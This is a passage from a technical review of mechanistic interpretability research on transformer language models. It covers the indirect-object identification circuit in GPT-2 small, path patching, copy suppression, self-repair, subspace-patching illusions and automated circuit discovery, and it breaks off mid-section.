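The gap in loss between tokens 50 and 500 also doesn't reflect anything that lowers both losses equally. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model's loss is 3.0 at token 50 and 2.6 at token 500. If removing some heads raises both losses by 0.5, the model is much worse but the gap is still 0.4. If removing other heads raises the losses by 0.1 and 0.3, the model gets worse by less, but the gap falls to 0.2.

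Something like this happens in real models. In *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models*, Kapl, Maile and colleagues (2026) repeated the controlled ablations on an ordinary 36-layer model with 3 billion parameters. As Yin and Steinhardt had found, removing induction heads shrank the loss gap between early and late tokens more, while removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more. But when Kapl and colleagues removed 9% of the heads and measured the loss at each position, removing function-vector heads also hurt the prediction of later tokens more. It did about as much harm early in the text as later on, so it changed the gap less.

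None of these experiments gives the percentage of the gap that induction heads explain in a large model. In small attention-only models, they explain nearly all of it. In larger models, they plausibly explain most of it, but this is unproven, and the share may depend on how engineers build the model. Kapl and colleagues also trained a model that grew from four layers to 36 by repeatedly duplicating some of them, and another that runs one block of eight layers twice. Both relied more on induction heads than the ordinary model did, for the loss gap and for few-shot tasks. In the model that grew, ten of the twelve strongest induction heads descended from two heads in the original four layers.

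## The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small, 2022

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) tried to trace one narrow behaviour of GPT-2 small all the way from the prompt to the prediction, whereas Olsson and colleagues had looked for one kind of attention head in 34 models. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Most of the team worked at Redwood Research, which also developed causal scrubbing.

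The behaviour is indirect object identification (IOI). If a sentence opens with "When Mary and John went to the store" and goes on with "John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary". Mary is the indirect object (IO) of the second clause and John is its subject (S). The first and second mentions of John are labelled S1 and S2, and the final "to", where the model makes its prediction, is labelled END.

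Wang and colleagues chose this task because it involves real grammar and because a simple procedure solves it: find the names, drop any that occurs twice, and output the remaining name. They expected a behaviour with such a simple solution to be easier to interpret than most, so their success is weak evidence about the model's other behaviours.

The test sentences came from 15 templates, with names from a list of 100. The subject comes first in the opening clause in half of the sentences and second in the other half, so the model can't succeed by always picking the name in the same position. Across 100,000 sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the wrong one, a gap that makes the right name about 35 times as probable. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases. *GPT-2 sometimes fails at IOI* later checked all of the roughly 9 million sentences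 that fit one of the two name orders and found that the wrong name had the higher logit in 1.348%.

The model gave the correct name an average probability of only 49%, since it also gave some to other words. The logit difference doesn't measure this, because anything that raises both names' logits equally cancels out. The circuit therefore explains why the model ranks "Mary" above "John", but not why it predicts a name there.

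### Three-name sentences and path patching

To test whether a head matters, the researchers replaced its output with a value computed from a second set of sentences. These used the same templates but three different names, as in "When Mary and John went to the store, Tom gave a drink to", so no name occurs twice and there is no single right answer.

To ablate a head, the team replaced its output at one position with its average output there over sentences from the same template with three different names. This average removes what varies between sentences, such as the particular names, and keeps what they share, such as the fact that a name belongs at this position. Averaging over the original two-name sentences would not work, because they all repeat a name and the average output of a head that detects repetition would still indicate the repetition. The team made this mistake at first, and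 ablating those heads seemed to have little effect.

Ablation shows whether a head matters but not which later parts of the model it acts on. For that, Wang and colleagues introduced path patching. Suppose the question is whether head A influences where a later head B attends, by changing B's query:

1. Run the model on the original sentence and on a matching three-name sentence, and save the activations from both runs.
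2. Run the original sentence again, but give A its output from the three-name sentence. Hold all the other heads at their saved original outputs, so that A can't reach B through a third head. Recompute the MLP layers and record the query that B would now have.
3. Run the original sentence once more and change only B's query, to the recorded one. Let everything after B respond as usual, and measure the logit difference.

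The result is

effect of A on B's query = logit difference in step 3 − normal logit difference,

averaged over more than 200 pairs of sentences. A large drop means that A normally sends B something the task needs. The receiving end can also be a key, a value or the final residual stream, and in the last case the experiment measures A's direct effect on the logits.

How closely the replacement matches the original makes a real difference. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) gives an example from GPT-2 in which the researchers wanted to know which heads use a particular number in the prompt. Corrupting the input to heads 5.6 and 6.1 made the model less likely to continue with a number of any kind. Patching in a different number had no effect through those heads, so they evidently don't carry information about which number it was. (Head 5.6 is head 6 of layer 5. Both counts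 start from zero, so it is the seventh head of the sixth layer.)

### The heads that write the name

Using path patching, the team found 26 heads and sorted them into seven classes. The ICLR listing for *Interpretability in the Wild* gives the number as 28, but the paper itself names 26. The table lists them in the order they act.

| Class | Heads | Active at | Attends to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
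| Previous Token | 2.2, 4.11 | token after S1 | S1 | copies S1 one position forward |
| Duplicate Token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | S2 | S1 | marks the name as repeated and gives its earlier position |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | S2 | token after S1 | same as Duplicate Token heads |
| S-Inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | END | S2 | steers Name Movers away from the subject |
| Name Mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | END | IO | raises the logit of the name it attends to |
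| Negative Name Mover | 10.7, 11.10 | END | IO | lowers the logit of the name it attends to |
| Backup Name Mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | END | varies | makes up for missing Name Movers |

The researchers worked backwards from the logits. They patched the direct route from each head's output at END to the logits, one head at a time. Only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. Patching 9.6, 9.9 or 10.0 lowered the logit difference substantially, so these heads normally push the model towards the right answer. Patching 10.7 or 11.10 raised it.

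The three helpful heads put an average of 59% of their attention on the IO, which suggested that they copy whichever name they attend to. In the team's first check, the more attention a head paid to a name in a given sentence, the more it raised that name's logit, with a correlation above 0.81. This could still be a peculiarity of the sentences, so the team also tested the heads' weights. They took the residual stream at a name's position after the first MLP layer, multiplied it by the head's OV matrix as if the head attended to nothing else, and converted the result into logits. For each of the three heads, the name was among the five highest logits more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. This tests copying more directly than Elhage and colleagues' eigenvalues, because it uses the names that the heads have to copy.

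Heads 10.7 and 11.10 do the same with the sign reversed. After flipping the sign of their OV matrices, the team got a copying score of 98%, against 12% for an average head. These heads reliably make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues speculated that they hedge the prediction, since the training loss is very high when a model is confident and wrong. Later researchers gave a fuller account.

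### How the model avoids the subject

A Name Mover copies whatever it attends to, so the model gets the right answer only if the Name Movers attend to "Mary" and not "John". Their attention depends on keys and queries. The key at "Mary" probably contains little task-specific information, because "Mary" comes before the repeated name. The team therefore looked for heads that affect the Name Movers' queries at END, and found 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, which they called S-Inhibition heads. When they patched all four at once, the Name Movers attended more to S1 and less to the IO.

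Their output could steer the Name Movers away from the token "John", wherever it occurs, or away from the position of S1, whatever name is there. Wang and colleagues called these the token signal and the position signal. To separate them, they ran the model on the original sentence but took the outputs of the S-Inhibition heads from a sentence with rearranged or different names. For the example sentence, with illustrative names, the six combinations are:

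| Names in the sentence that supplies the signals | Position signal | Token signal | Logit difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary, John … John | original | original | 3.55 |
| Anna, Paul … Paul | original | unrelated | 2.45 |
| John, Mary … Mary | original | inverted | 1.77 |
| John, Mary … John | inverted | original | −0.99 |
| Paul, Anna … Paul | inverted | unrelated | −1.96 |
| Mary, John … Mary | inverted | inverted | −3.16 |

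The six results are close to a simple sum:

logit difference ≈ 2.31p + 0.99t.

Here p is 1 if the position signal is original and −1 if it is inverted, and t is 1, 0 or −1 for an original, unrelated or inverted token signal. The average error is 7% of the normal logit difference. The position signal has more than twice the weight of the token signal. In the fourth row of results, the signal carries the right name but the wrong position, and the model gives "John" a higher logit than "Mary".

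The team didn't fully work out how the model encodes the position, but they suspected that it mostly uses the distance between S1 and S2. When they patched in the signal from sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between S1 and S2, the logit difference went from 3.56 to 3.57.

### Induction heads as pointers

S-Inhibition heads put about half of their attention on S2. They write the position of S1 without attending to it, so some earlier head must already have written that information at S2. Path patching into the S-Inhibition heads' values identified four earlier heads that do this.

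Two of the four heads, 0.1 and 3.0, attend from S2 back to S1. To test whether they do this for repeated tokens in general, the team ran the model on 100 random tokens followed by the same 100 again. Both heads were among the three that attended most strongly to the earlier copy of the current token. The other two, 5.5 and 6.9, attend to the token just after S1, as induction heads would. Induction heads should depend on previous-token heads through their keys, so the team patched into the keys of 5.5 and 6.9. This identified 2.2 and 4.11, which had the highest previous-token scores in the model on the random sequences. On the same sequences, 5.5 and 6.9 had two of the five highest scores for prefix matching, and both raised the logit of the token that came next.

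An induction head ordinarily copies the token it attends to. In the example, this is "went", which followed the first "John", and promoting "went" doesn't help the model choose between Mary and John. The circuit instead uses the position of the match, which the Duplicate Token and Induction heads pass on instead of the token's identity. When Wang and colleagues patched in outputs of these heads from sentences with altered positions, the logit difference fell by at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-Inhibition heads in the same way. When they changed the repeated name but kept its position, the fall was less than 8% of that size. The token signal presumably comes from S2 itself, where the residual stream contains "John" from the start.

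The evidence for the Induction heads and Duplicate Token heads is weaker than for the Name Movers. The team didn't work out how the Induction heads turn a match into a position, or analyse their weights as Elhage and colleagues had done. They also didn't check whether the Duplicate Token heads' OV matrices copy positions. They attributed the missing checks to lack of time.

Wang and colleagues included three more heads, 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, in the circuit because they affect the S-Inhibition heads' keys. They called these heads "fuzzy" because the heads also attend to other tokens. Head 5.8 puts less than 10% of its attention on the token after S1, and 0.10 did not stand out in the test for repeated random tokens. In ordinary web text, however, when the current token is a repeated name, 0.10 does attend to the earlier mention.

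### Backup Name Movers

To check whether they had missed any Name Movers, the researchers ablated all three at once. The logit difference fell by only 5%, far less than expected if these heads accounted for most of the model's performance. Other heads had begun to write the name. The two Negative Name Movers also pushed less against the right answer, and 10.7 even began to push towards it.

The team ran path patching again on the damaged model and kept the eight heads with the largest helpful effects that didn't already belong to another class. They admitted that the cut-off, an effect of at least 2%, was arbitrary. Four of the eight behave much like Name Movers even in the intact model. Two attend equally to S1 and the IO and copy both, one attends more to S1, and one attends to S2. The name "Backup Name Mover" therefore describes what these heads do after an ablation more than it describes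 a shared mechanism.

Wang and colleagues suggested, but didn't test, that the backups come from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them. Whatever the cause, the backup heads show that redundancy can hide a component's importance from ablation. The Name Movers have the largest direct effect in favour of the right name in the intact model, but they would seem unimportant if judged only by the 5% fall.

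### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

The team wanted to measure how good the whole explanation was, and proposed three tests. Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(C) is the average logit difference when everything outside C is ablated, although the MLP layers always stay in place. A circuit is faithful if

|F(M) − F(C)|

is small. For the 26 heads the gap was 0.46, or 13% of 3.56, so the circuit achieves 87% of the model's performance.

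Wang and colleagues also tested a naive circuit, which leaves out the Negative and Backup Name Movers and the three fuzzy heads. It has only 13 heads, but its logit difference was only 0.1 from the model's, probably because omitting the Negative Name Movers raises the logit difference while omitting some of the other heads lowers it. The team also found that ablating both Negative Name Movers in the full circuit raises its logit difference to 4.07, well above the model's, which supports this explanation. A circuit can thus get closer to the model's score by leaving out parts that the model uses.

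Completeness is meant to catch such omissions. Suppose that a model has two identical routes to the answer and either is enough. A circuit with only one of them is perfectly faithful. But if the experimenter ablates that route in both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model carries on. A circuit is complete if, for every subset K of its heads,

|F(C \ K) − F(M \ K)|

is small, where C \ K means the circuit without K. When K is empty, this is the faithfulness test again.

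A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so the team tried only some of them. For random subsets and for whole classes of heads, the gaps were small for the full circuit and much larger for the naive one. If K is the set of Name Movers, for instance, the model keeps about 95% of its logit difference because of the backup heads, which the naive circuit lacks. The team then searched greedily for large gaps, adding one head at a time to K. This search found gaps of up to 3.09 for the full circuit, or 87% of the model's whole logit difference, and gaps about as large for the naive circuit.

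The greedy search is the most important of these results. It shows that components outside the circuit matter a lot once certain heads are missing, and the 26-head circuit does no better on it than one half the size. It also gives little idea of which components to add to the circuit. One of the worst subsets contained two Name Movers, two Induction heads and a Previous Token head, and the team couldn't interpret such mixtures.

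The third test, minimality, is meant to catch idle components. For every head v in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which

|F(C \ (K ∪ {v})) − F(C \ K)|

is large. In words, removing v should make a difference at least when the heads in K are already gone. Every head passed with a change of at least 1% of the model's logit difference.

The test is easy to pass because the researchers could choose a favourable K for each head. Backup heads 9.0 and 11.9 passed because ablating one of the two lowered the logit difference from 0.45 to 0.41 when all other Name Movers of every kind had been removed. A change in either direction also counts. Ablating 9.6 after the other two Name Movers raised the logit difference from 1.91 to 2.11, and this was taken as evidence that 9.6 belongs in the circuit.

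*An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics* uses a toy example to show how a circuit can pass all three tests and still contain useless parts. One node does the task alone, and two others always output +1 and −1. Removing either of these spoils the answer, so each passes the minimality test. Removing both changes nothing, so the first node alone also passes all three tests. The same post notes that a circuit must include any backup heads to count as complete. Whether this requirement is reasonable depends on whether the circuit is supposed to describe what the model normally does or everything it could do.

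### Sentences designed to mislead the model

An explanation should also predict something new. If the model identifies the subject by detecting which name is repeated, repeating the other name too should confuse it. Wang and colleagues inserted an unrelated remark about the indirect object, such as "Mary had a good day", between the trip to the store and the gift, so that both names occurred twice. The extra sentence might hurt performance just by making the text longer, so in a control condition the inserted remark was about the subject instead ("John had a good day").

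| Sentences | Logit difference | Wrong name preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.55 | 0.7% |
| Subject mentioned again (control) | 3.64 | 0.4% |
| Indirect object mentioned again | 1.23 | 23.4% |

The control rules out length as the cause, and the effect went in the predicted direction. But the model still ranked the right name higher in more than three quarters of the misleading sentences. The three-step procedure gives no answer for these sentences, because it discards both names. The model must either tell the names apart in some other way or treat the two repetitions differently. Wang and colleagues found that the S-Inhibition heads attend to the second "Mary" as well as to S2, a pattern their analysis didn't cover. They also conceded that someone could have thought of these sentences without knowing anything about the circuit.

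### The method and its gaps

Other researchers could copy the procedure, which is to start at the output, use path patching to find the heads that affect it directly, work out what those heads do, and repeat the search for whatever feeds into them. Once the search is finished, the researcher reports how much of the model's behaviour the circuit reproduces. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) used path patching to trace the circuit for a second task, about the colours of objects.

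The work on GPT-2 small measured how much the network's answers depend on the circuit, which the curve-detector work never did for its ten neurons. But it explains each part in less depth. The curve-detector researchers read the neurons' weights and wrote replacements by hand, while in GPT-2 small researchers tested the weights of only the Name Movers and Negative Name Movers, and nobody tried to rebuild a head. The 87% faithfulness figure also makes the circuit look better on its own than it does alongside the greedy search results.

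The largest gap is the MLP layers, which do something essential that the circuit doesn't describe. Wang and colleagues left them in place throughout because only attention heads move information between positions. Ablating the first MLP layer alone makes the model give the wrong name the higher logit. Ablating any other single MLP layer does little harm, but ablating all the others together lowers the logit difference to −1.1. The team also didn't explain why the S-Inhibition heads attend to S2, what layer normalisation contributes, or where the backup behaviour comes from. In a first look at the larger GPT-2 medium, they again found that only a few heads affect the logits directly, but some of those heads attend to neither name.

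The circuit is also an average over many sentences, which the model may not all handle the same way. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt and finds that the circuits fall into groups by sentence format. All the main scores compare averages too, so a circuit could match the model's average while getting different sentences wrong. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) uses the indirect-object circuit to examine whether circuits reproduce a model's errors.

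## What the heads of the indirect-object circuit do, 2023 to 2026

Wang and colleagues guessed that the Negative Name Movers hedge the model's predictions and that the backup heads exist because of dropout, but they tested neither guess. Later researchers replaced the first guess with a detailed mechanism and found that dropout can't fully explain the backup heads. They also looked for the signal that the S-Inhibition heads send and tested whether the same heads serve other tasks.

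### Copy suppression

Head 10.7, the stronger of the two Negative Name Movers, lowers the logit of the right name. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) explained why in *Copy Suppression* by studying the head on ordinary web text. Given "All's fair in love and", the earlier layers of GPT-2 small tend to predict "love" because the word has already appeared. Head 10.7 attends back to "love" and lowers its logit, which makes "war" more likely. The head performs this copy suppression when earlier layers predict a token that is already in the context. In the sentence about the store, "Mary" is such a token once the Name Movers have copied it, so the head suppresses it too.

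The head's weights support this account. McDougall and colleagues built a query from the vector that stands for predicting a given token, and compared it with the keys of all tokens. For 95.72% of the vocabulary, the best match was that token's own key. For 84.70% of the vocabulary, the token the head attends to is among the ten it suppresses most. Many of the exceptions are function words such as "of" and "the".

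To measure how much of the head's work this explains, they removed everything else it does. They kept its attention only to the 5% of context tokens that the model already predicted most strongly, and kept only the part of its output that lowers those tokens. They then measured how far the model's predictions moved from normal, using the KL divergence between the two probability distributions:

effect explained = 1 − (divergence with only copy suppression kept ÷ divergence with the head's direct effect ablated).

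The result was 76.9% on OpenWebText, an open copy of GPT-2's training data. It drops to 45% when measured by the absolute change in loss at each token. The same kind of filter also preserves more than half the effect of many other heads, so 76.9% is less distinctive than it sounds. In a stricter test, McDougall and colleagues computed the head's attention from the direction of the predicted token alone. This preserved only 25% of the effect, or 61% after adjustments such as counting related words as matches. Copy suppression is clearly the head's main function, but what triggers its attention is only partly understood.

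Researchers also don't know why training produces such a head. McDougall and colleagues considered three theories. The head may curb overconfidence, which is close to the original guess about hedging. It may correct naive copying by earlier heads. Or it may cancel a tendency to repeat the current token, which arises because GPT-2 small uses the same matrix to read tokens and to score them. The last theory can't explain every case, because they also found copy suppression, though weaker, in Pythia models, which use separate matrices. Head 10.7 does reduce overconfidence, while most heads increase it, but this may be a side effect. Hedging is therefore still a possible reason why the head exists, but it is no longer the description of what the head does.

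Evidence on the naive-copying theory is mixed. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) describes copy-suppressing heads that work in parallel with the copying head, so they don't receive its output and can't be correcting its errors. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) tracked the indirect-object task during the training of Pythia models. At step 2,000 of 143,000, the 160-million-parameter model ranked the right name above the repeated one in only 31.7% of sentences, even though its loss on ordinary text was still falling. They traced part of this failure to a set of heads that copy the repeated name. Averaging out these heads' output raised the logit difference by 0.80, and when the researchers changed the name at S1, the heads' contribution shifted to the new name.

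In the early model, the head that most strongly lowers the score of the repeated name in the finished model gave that name less than 1% of its attention. Transplanting the final weights of such a head into the early model produced 35% to 68% of the eventual improvement, depending on model size. Copying develops before suppression, as the theory predicts. But this head lowers the score of the wrong name, while head 10.7 lowers the score of the right one, so they may not be the same kind of head.

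### Self-repair and the backup heads

Copy suppression also partly explains why ablating all three Name Movers barely hurts the model. When no head has copied "Mary", the two Negative Name Movers have nothing to suppress. McDougall and colleagues attributed 39% of the compensation to these two heads. Much of the rest comes from the backup heads, which work differently. The weights suggest that they attend less to a name when a Name Mover has already copied it, so they attend to it more after the ablation. It is unclear what they respond to, but it is mostly not the direction that stands for predicting the name, because removing that direction from the Name Movers' output made little difference to most backup heads.

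Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found that the backup heads copy names on ordinary text with nothing ablated. When they gave these heads the residual stream that the Name Movers normally read, the heads began copying names in the indirect-object task too. They suggest that several heads can do the same job, and that a later one does it only if no earlier one has. They add that this can't be true of every head, since previous-token and induction heads don't seem to have replacements.

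*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) tested the guess about dropout on a 7-billion-parameter model trained without it. The experiments used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one asking which sport Honus Wagner played. They replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its output on other prompts. In many cases, a later attention layer then contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the top prediction, also lowered it less. In the middle layers, the two effects together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

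McGrath and colleagues showed that self-repair doesn't need dropout. They concluded that this disproved the dropout hypothesis, but dropout could still have strengthened self-repair in GPT-2 small. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of Name Mover 9.9 grew when the model was trained further on indirect-object sentences, and again proposes dropout as a cause, without testing it. McGrath and colleagues instead suggest, also without testing it, that training sometimes breaks parts of a network by accident, which would favor networks with spare parts.

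Some self-repair involves no spare parts at all. Rushing and Nanda measured it for single heads as

self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect on it.

If a head adds 0.5 to the logit directly, but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Part of that comes from the normalising step before the logits, which divides the residual stream by its size, S. Removing a head's output usually shrinks the stream to a smaller size S′, so everything left in it counts for more:

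change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original logit is 15 and the stream shrinks so that S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then +0.30 and the second −0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, even though no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate that normalisation makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect on average. Some of the compensation also comes from small sets of neurons that normally cancel part of what a head writes, and cancel less when the head is removed. These neurons differ from prompt to prompt.

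### What self-repair means for ablation

Rushing and Nanda found partial self-repair for many later heads in several model families on ordinary text, but the amount of repair varied so much between tokens that some ablations improved the prediction. If later parts of a model fully make up for the loss of a head with a large direct effect, it isn't clear whether that head should count as important.

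Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less damaging for finding circuits than it sounds. A circuit study only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter so much more than the rest that partial repair doesn't hide them. But repair can be nearly complete on a narrow task, as it is with the Name Movers, and heads near the cut-off could easily be misclassified. Rushing and Nanda advise against replacing outputs with zeros, which disturbs the size of the residual stream most, and recommend holding the normalisation fixed or using path patching.

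Wang and colleagues found the backup heads by removing the Name Movers first, and *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) measures how much that step helps. Ranking heads by ordinary single ablations gives a 0.60 probability that one of the eight known backup heads outranks a randomly chosen other head, which is not much better than chance. Ranking them by how much more they matter once the Name Movers are gone raises the probability to 0.94.

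*Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that opposing parts are already active in the intact model, so looking for compensation only after a deletion is misleading. It identifies seven heads that play this opposing role in the indirect-object task. The Negative Name Movers fit that description well.

### S-Inhibition heads and the subspace illusion

The S-Inhibition heads mainly tell the Name Movers which position to avoid, the first name or the second. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, tried to find a single direction that carries this signal. They used distributed alignment search, a method that trains a direction v, of length one, until patching along it changes the model's answer in the desired way. If a and b are the activations on two prompts, patching from the first into the second gives

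patched activation = b + (v·a − v·b) v.

Such a patch can change the answer even if the model never uses v. Imagine a layer with two activations, (h₁, h₂). The first is 1 when Mary is named first and −1 when John is, but nothing later in the network reads it. The second is 0 on every prompt, though later layers would respond if it changed. The two prompts give a = (1, 0) and b = (−1, 0). Patching along the diagonal v = (1, 1)/√2 gives

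(−1, 0) + √2 × (1, 1)/√2 = (0, 1).

Now h₂ is 1, a value no prompt produces, and the answer changes. Patching h₁ alone, h₂ alone or the whole layer would not change the answer. Patching along the diagonal works because h₁ differs between the prompts and h₂ can affect the output. Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion, in which the patch activates a dormant pathway.

They found a real case in the MLP of layer 8, which lies between the S-Inhibition heads and the Name Movers but contributes little to the task. The table shows how much each patch at END reduced the logit difference. A reduction above 100% means that the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

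| What the patch replaces | Reduction |
|---|---|
| Learned direction in the layer-8 MLP | 46.7% |
| The same, minus the part that the MLP's output weights ignore | 13.5% |
| The whole layer-8 MLP | −8% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream after layer 8 | 140.7% |
| The same, minus the part that the Name Movers' queries ignore | 127.5% |
| The whole residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% |

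The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least three quarters of its activation space has no effect on the output. That space can contain many directions like h₁. The search even found an effective direction after the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, which is evidence against the idea that the search had found something the layer learned.

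The direction in the residual stream is much better supported. The S-Inhibition heads write to it, and it lies close to the direction that most affects where the Name Movers attend, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. This is good evidence for the position signal. The signal's size is less certain, because *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) points out that patching this direction, too, has a larger effect than patching the whole stream.

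Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, defended the search method, which some of them had developed. They regard such directions as facts about how networks spread information over many neurons, not as illusions. They also argued that the test for an illusion rejects good explanations. Their example is a small network from the original paper, with hidden values (x, 0, x) and output 2h₂ + h₃. The third value plainly carries the input to the output, yet removing the part of its direction that the output weights ignore leaves only 20% of the patch's effect.

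That 20% depends on whether the remaining vector is rescaled to length one. It starts out shorter than that, which weakens the patch. Rescaling gives it its full effect, but does the same for the illusory direction in the same network. The test therefore can't separate good from bad directions in this example, with or without rescaling. The random weights and the failure of the whole-MLP patch are better evidence against the MLP direction.

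Wu and colleagues also objected that patching the MLP direction made the model choose the wrong name in only 4.2% of cases, which they called a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a partial shift matters when several components contribute to the behavior. The two sides agree that this MLP has little to do with the position of the names. They disagree about whether the method misleads researchers or only fails sometimes, and the answer depends largely on whether a researcher measures logit differences or changed answers.

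In the reply, Wu and colleagues also trained directions on the outputs of layer 8's heads, which include the S-Inhibition heads 8.6 and 8.10. These two mattered most, as in the original study, but patching them together changed fewer than 20% of answers, compared with about 48% for the layer's whole attention output. Patching any single head changed no answers. Each head may still carry some of the signal, because a head can shift the logits without changing the answer, but the signal seems to be spread beyond the named heads. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) reports a related problem with a fast automated method, which gives S-Inhibition heads low individual scores and misses some of them when it is set to keep only a few connections.

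*Talking Heads* (2024) recovers a large part of the circuit from the weights alone, by splitting the matrices of heads such as 7.9 into components and measuring how strongly the components connect to other heads. It also lists heads in layer 6 with strong connections to Name Mover 9.9 that earlier work had missed.

### Reuse in a second task

Understanding a circuit for one kind of sentence would be more useful if the model used the same parts for other tasks. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compares the indirect-object task with a task about coloured objects. For example, a prompt mentions a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, then asks for the colour of the pencil. GPT-2 small did poorly on this task, so the researchers used GPT-2 medium, after first finding all the parts of the original circuit in it.

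The indirect-object and colour tasks both start with heads that detect a repeated word and end with heads that copy a word from the context, often the same heads. Of the 32 heads that ranked in the top 2% for either task, 25 (78%) did so for both. The tasks differ in the middle. In the colour task, three "content gatherer" heads take information from the question and use it to direct the copying heads' attention, whereas the inhibition heads in the indirect-object task steer that attention away from certain words. Blocking the content gatherers' attention to the question reduced accuracy to 35%, about the rate expected from guessing among three colours.

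GPT-2 medium always answered with one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time. Its inhibition heads were active, but they attended to all the colours instead of just the wrong ones. Forcing three inhibition heads and one negative head to split their attention between the two wrong colours raised accuracy to 93.7%, with no new mistakes.

The intervention depends on knowing which colours are wrong, so it isn't a way to improve the model. The negative head lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so its share of the gain is unsurprising. The result for the three inhibition heads is more informative. Changing them alone raised accuracy to 81.5%, and the copying heads then attended less to the wrong colours, as expected from the indirect-object circuit. Inhibition and copying therefore appear to work as a unit that the model can apply to different material.

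*Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* (2025) describes a similar division of labour in a much simpler network, a one-layer model that solves a symbolic version of the task with two heads. One head gathers evidence for the answer and the other suppresses the alternatives. The model fails with only one head. The extent of reuse has to be tested in each new setting, and *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) warns against assuming either reuse or its absence.

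### The head classes in 2026

| Class | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Previous Token | Confirmed | The same role reappears in GPT-2 medium |
| Duplicate Token and Induction | Confirmed in role, unclear in mechanism | They also detect repetition in the colour task, but how a match becomes a position signal is unexplained |
| S-Inhibition | Confirmed, with wider membership | The position signal is real, but more than four heads seem to carry it |
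| Name Mover | Confirmed | Copying heads do the same job for names and colours |
| Negative Name Mover | Redescribed | They suppress copying in general; why they form is unclear |
| Backup Name Mover | Redescribed | They also copy names in the intact model; what holds them back is unclear |

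## Tests of the indirect-object circuit as a whole, 2023 to 2026

Most of the head classes held up when researchers examined them one at a time. But a circuit is also a claim about how the heads work together and which parts of the model can be left out of the explanation. That claim was harder to test, partly because researchers were by then using the circuit as the standard for judging new methods.

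### ACDC and the answer key

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the slowest part of the 2022 work, the long series of patching experiments that settles which connections matter. (Arthur Conmy had also worked on the original circuit.) Their algorithm, ACDC, treats the model as a graph. The nodes are attention heads and MLP layers, and an edge is the route by which one component's output reaches a later component. GPT-2 small has about 32,000 edges. The algorithm works backwards through them:

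1. Start with the whole graph and visit the nodes in order, from the output to the input.
2. At each node, take one incoming edge and replace what it carries with its value on a three-name sentence, in which no name is repeated.
3. Measure how far the model's predictions have moved. If the change is small, remove the edge for good, so that it carries the three-name value from then on.
4. Move on to the next edge. The circuit is whatever remains at the end.

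With G for the full model, H for the current subgraph and D for the KL divergence between their predictions, the rule for removing an edge is

D(G‖H without the edge) − D(G‖H) < τ.

A higher threshold τ gives a smaller circuit. In the main run, on 50 sentences from one template, ACDC took eight minutes on one GPU and kept nine heads, all among the 26 that Wang and colleagues had found. It missed the Negative Name Movers but found them with a much lower threshold, along with heads such as 9.2 and 11.11 that are not in the 2022 analysis. When Conmy and colleagues used the logit difference instead of the KL divergence, ACDC never found the Negative Name Movers, because removing a head that works against the right answer improves the score.

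To test whether an algorithm finds the right circuit, researchers need to know that circuit in advance. They do for tiny transformers that a compiler builds from a program. For a trained language model, the best available substitute was a circuit that people had worked out by hand, so Conmy and colleagues counted every edge in that circuit as correct and every other edge as wrong. On this test, their algorithm, ACDC, scored 0.87, which is roughly the probability that it ranks a correct edge above a wrong one.

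The reference circuit was partly guesswork. Wang and colleagues had described connections between classes of heads, so Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the next and added all the links to the MLP layers, which made 1,041 edges. They warned that such a circuit probably includes edges that play no role and omits important ones. If heads 9.2 and 11.11 do contribute to the task, scoring against this circuit penalizes an algorithm for finding them. Later work still made this kind of comparison. In *IBCircuit*, Bian, Niu and colleagues (2025) find circuits by adding noise to components and learning which ones the model needs, and they also tested whether their method could reproduce circuits from earlier work.

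### Edge attribution and a shared benchmark

ACDC has to run the model again for every edge. Edge attribution patching, which Aaquib Syed and colleagues introduced, estimates the effect of every swap from gradients instead:

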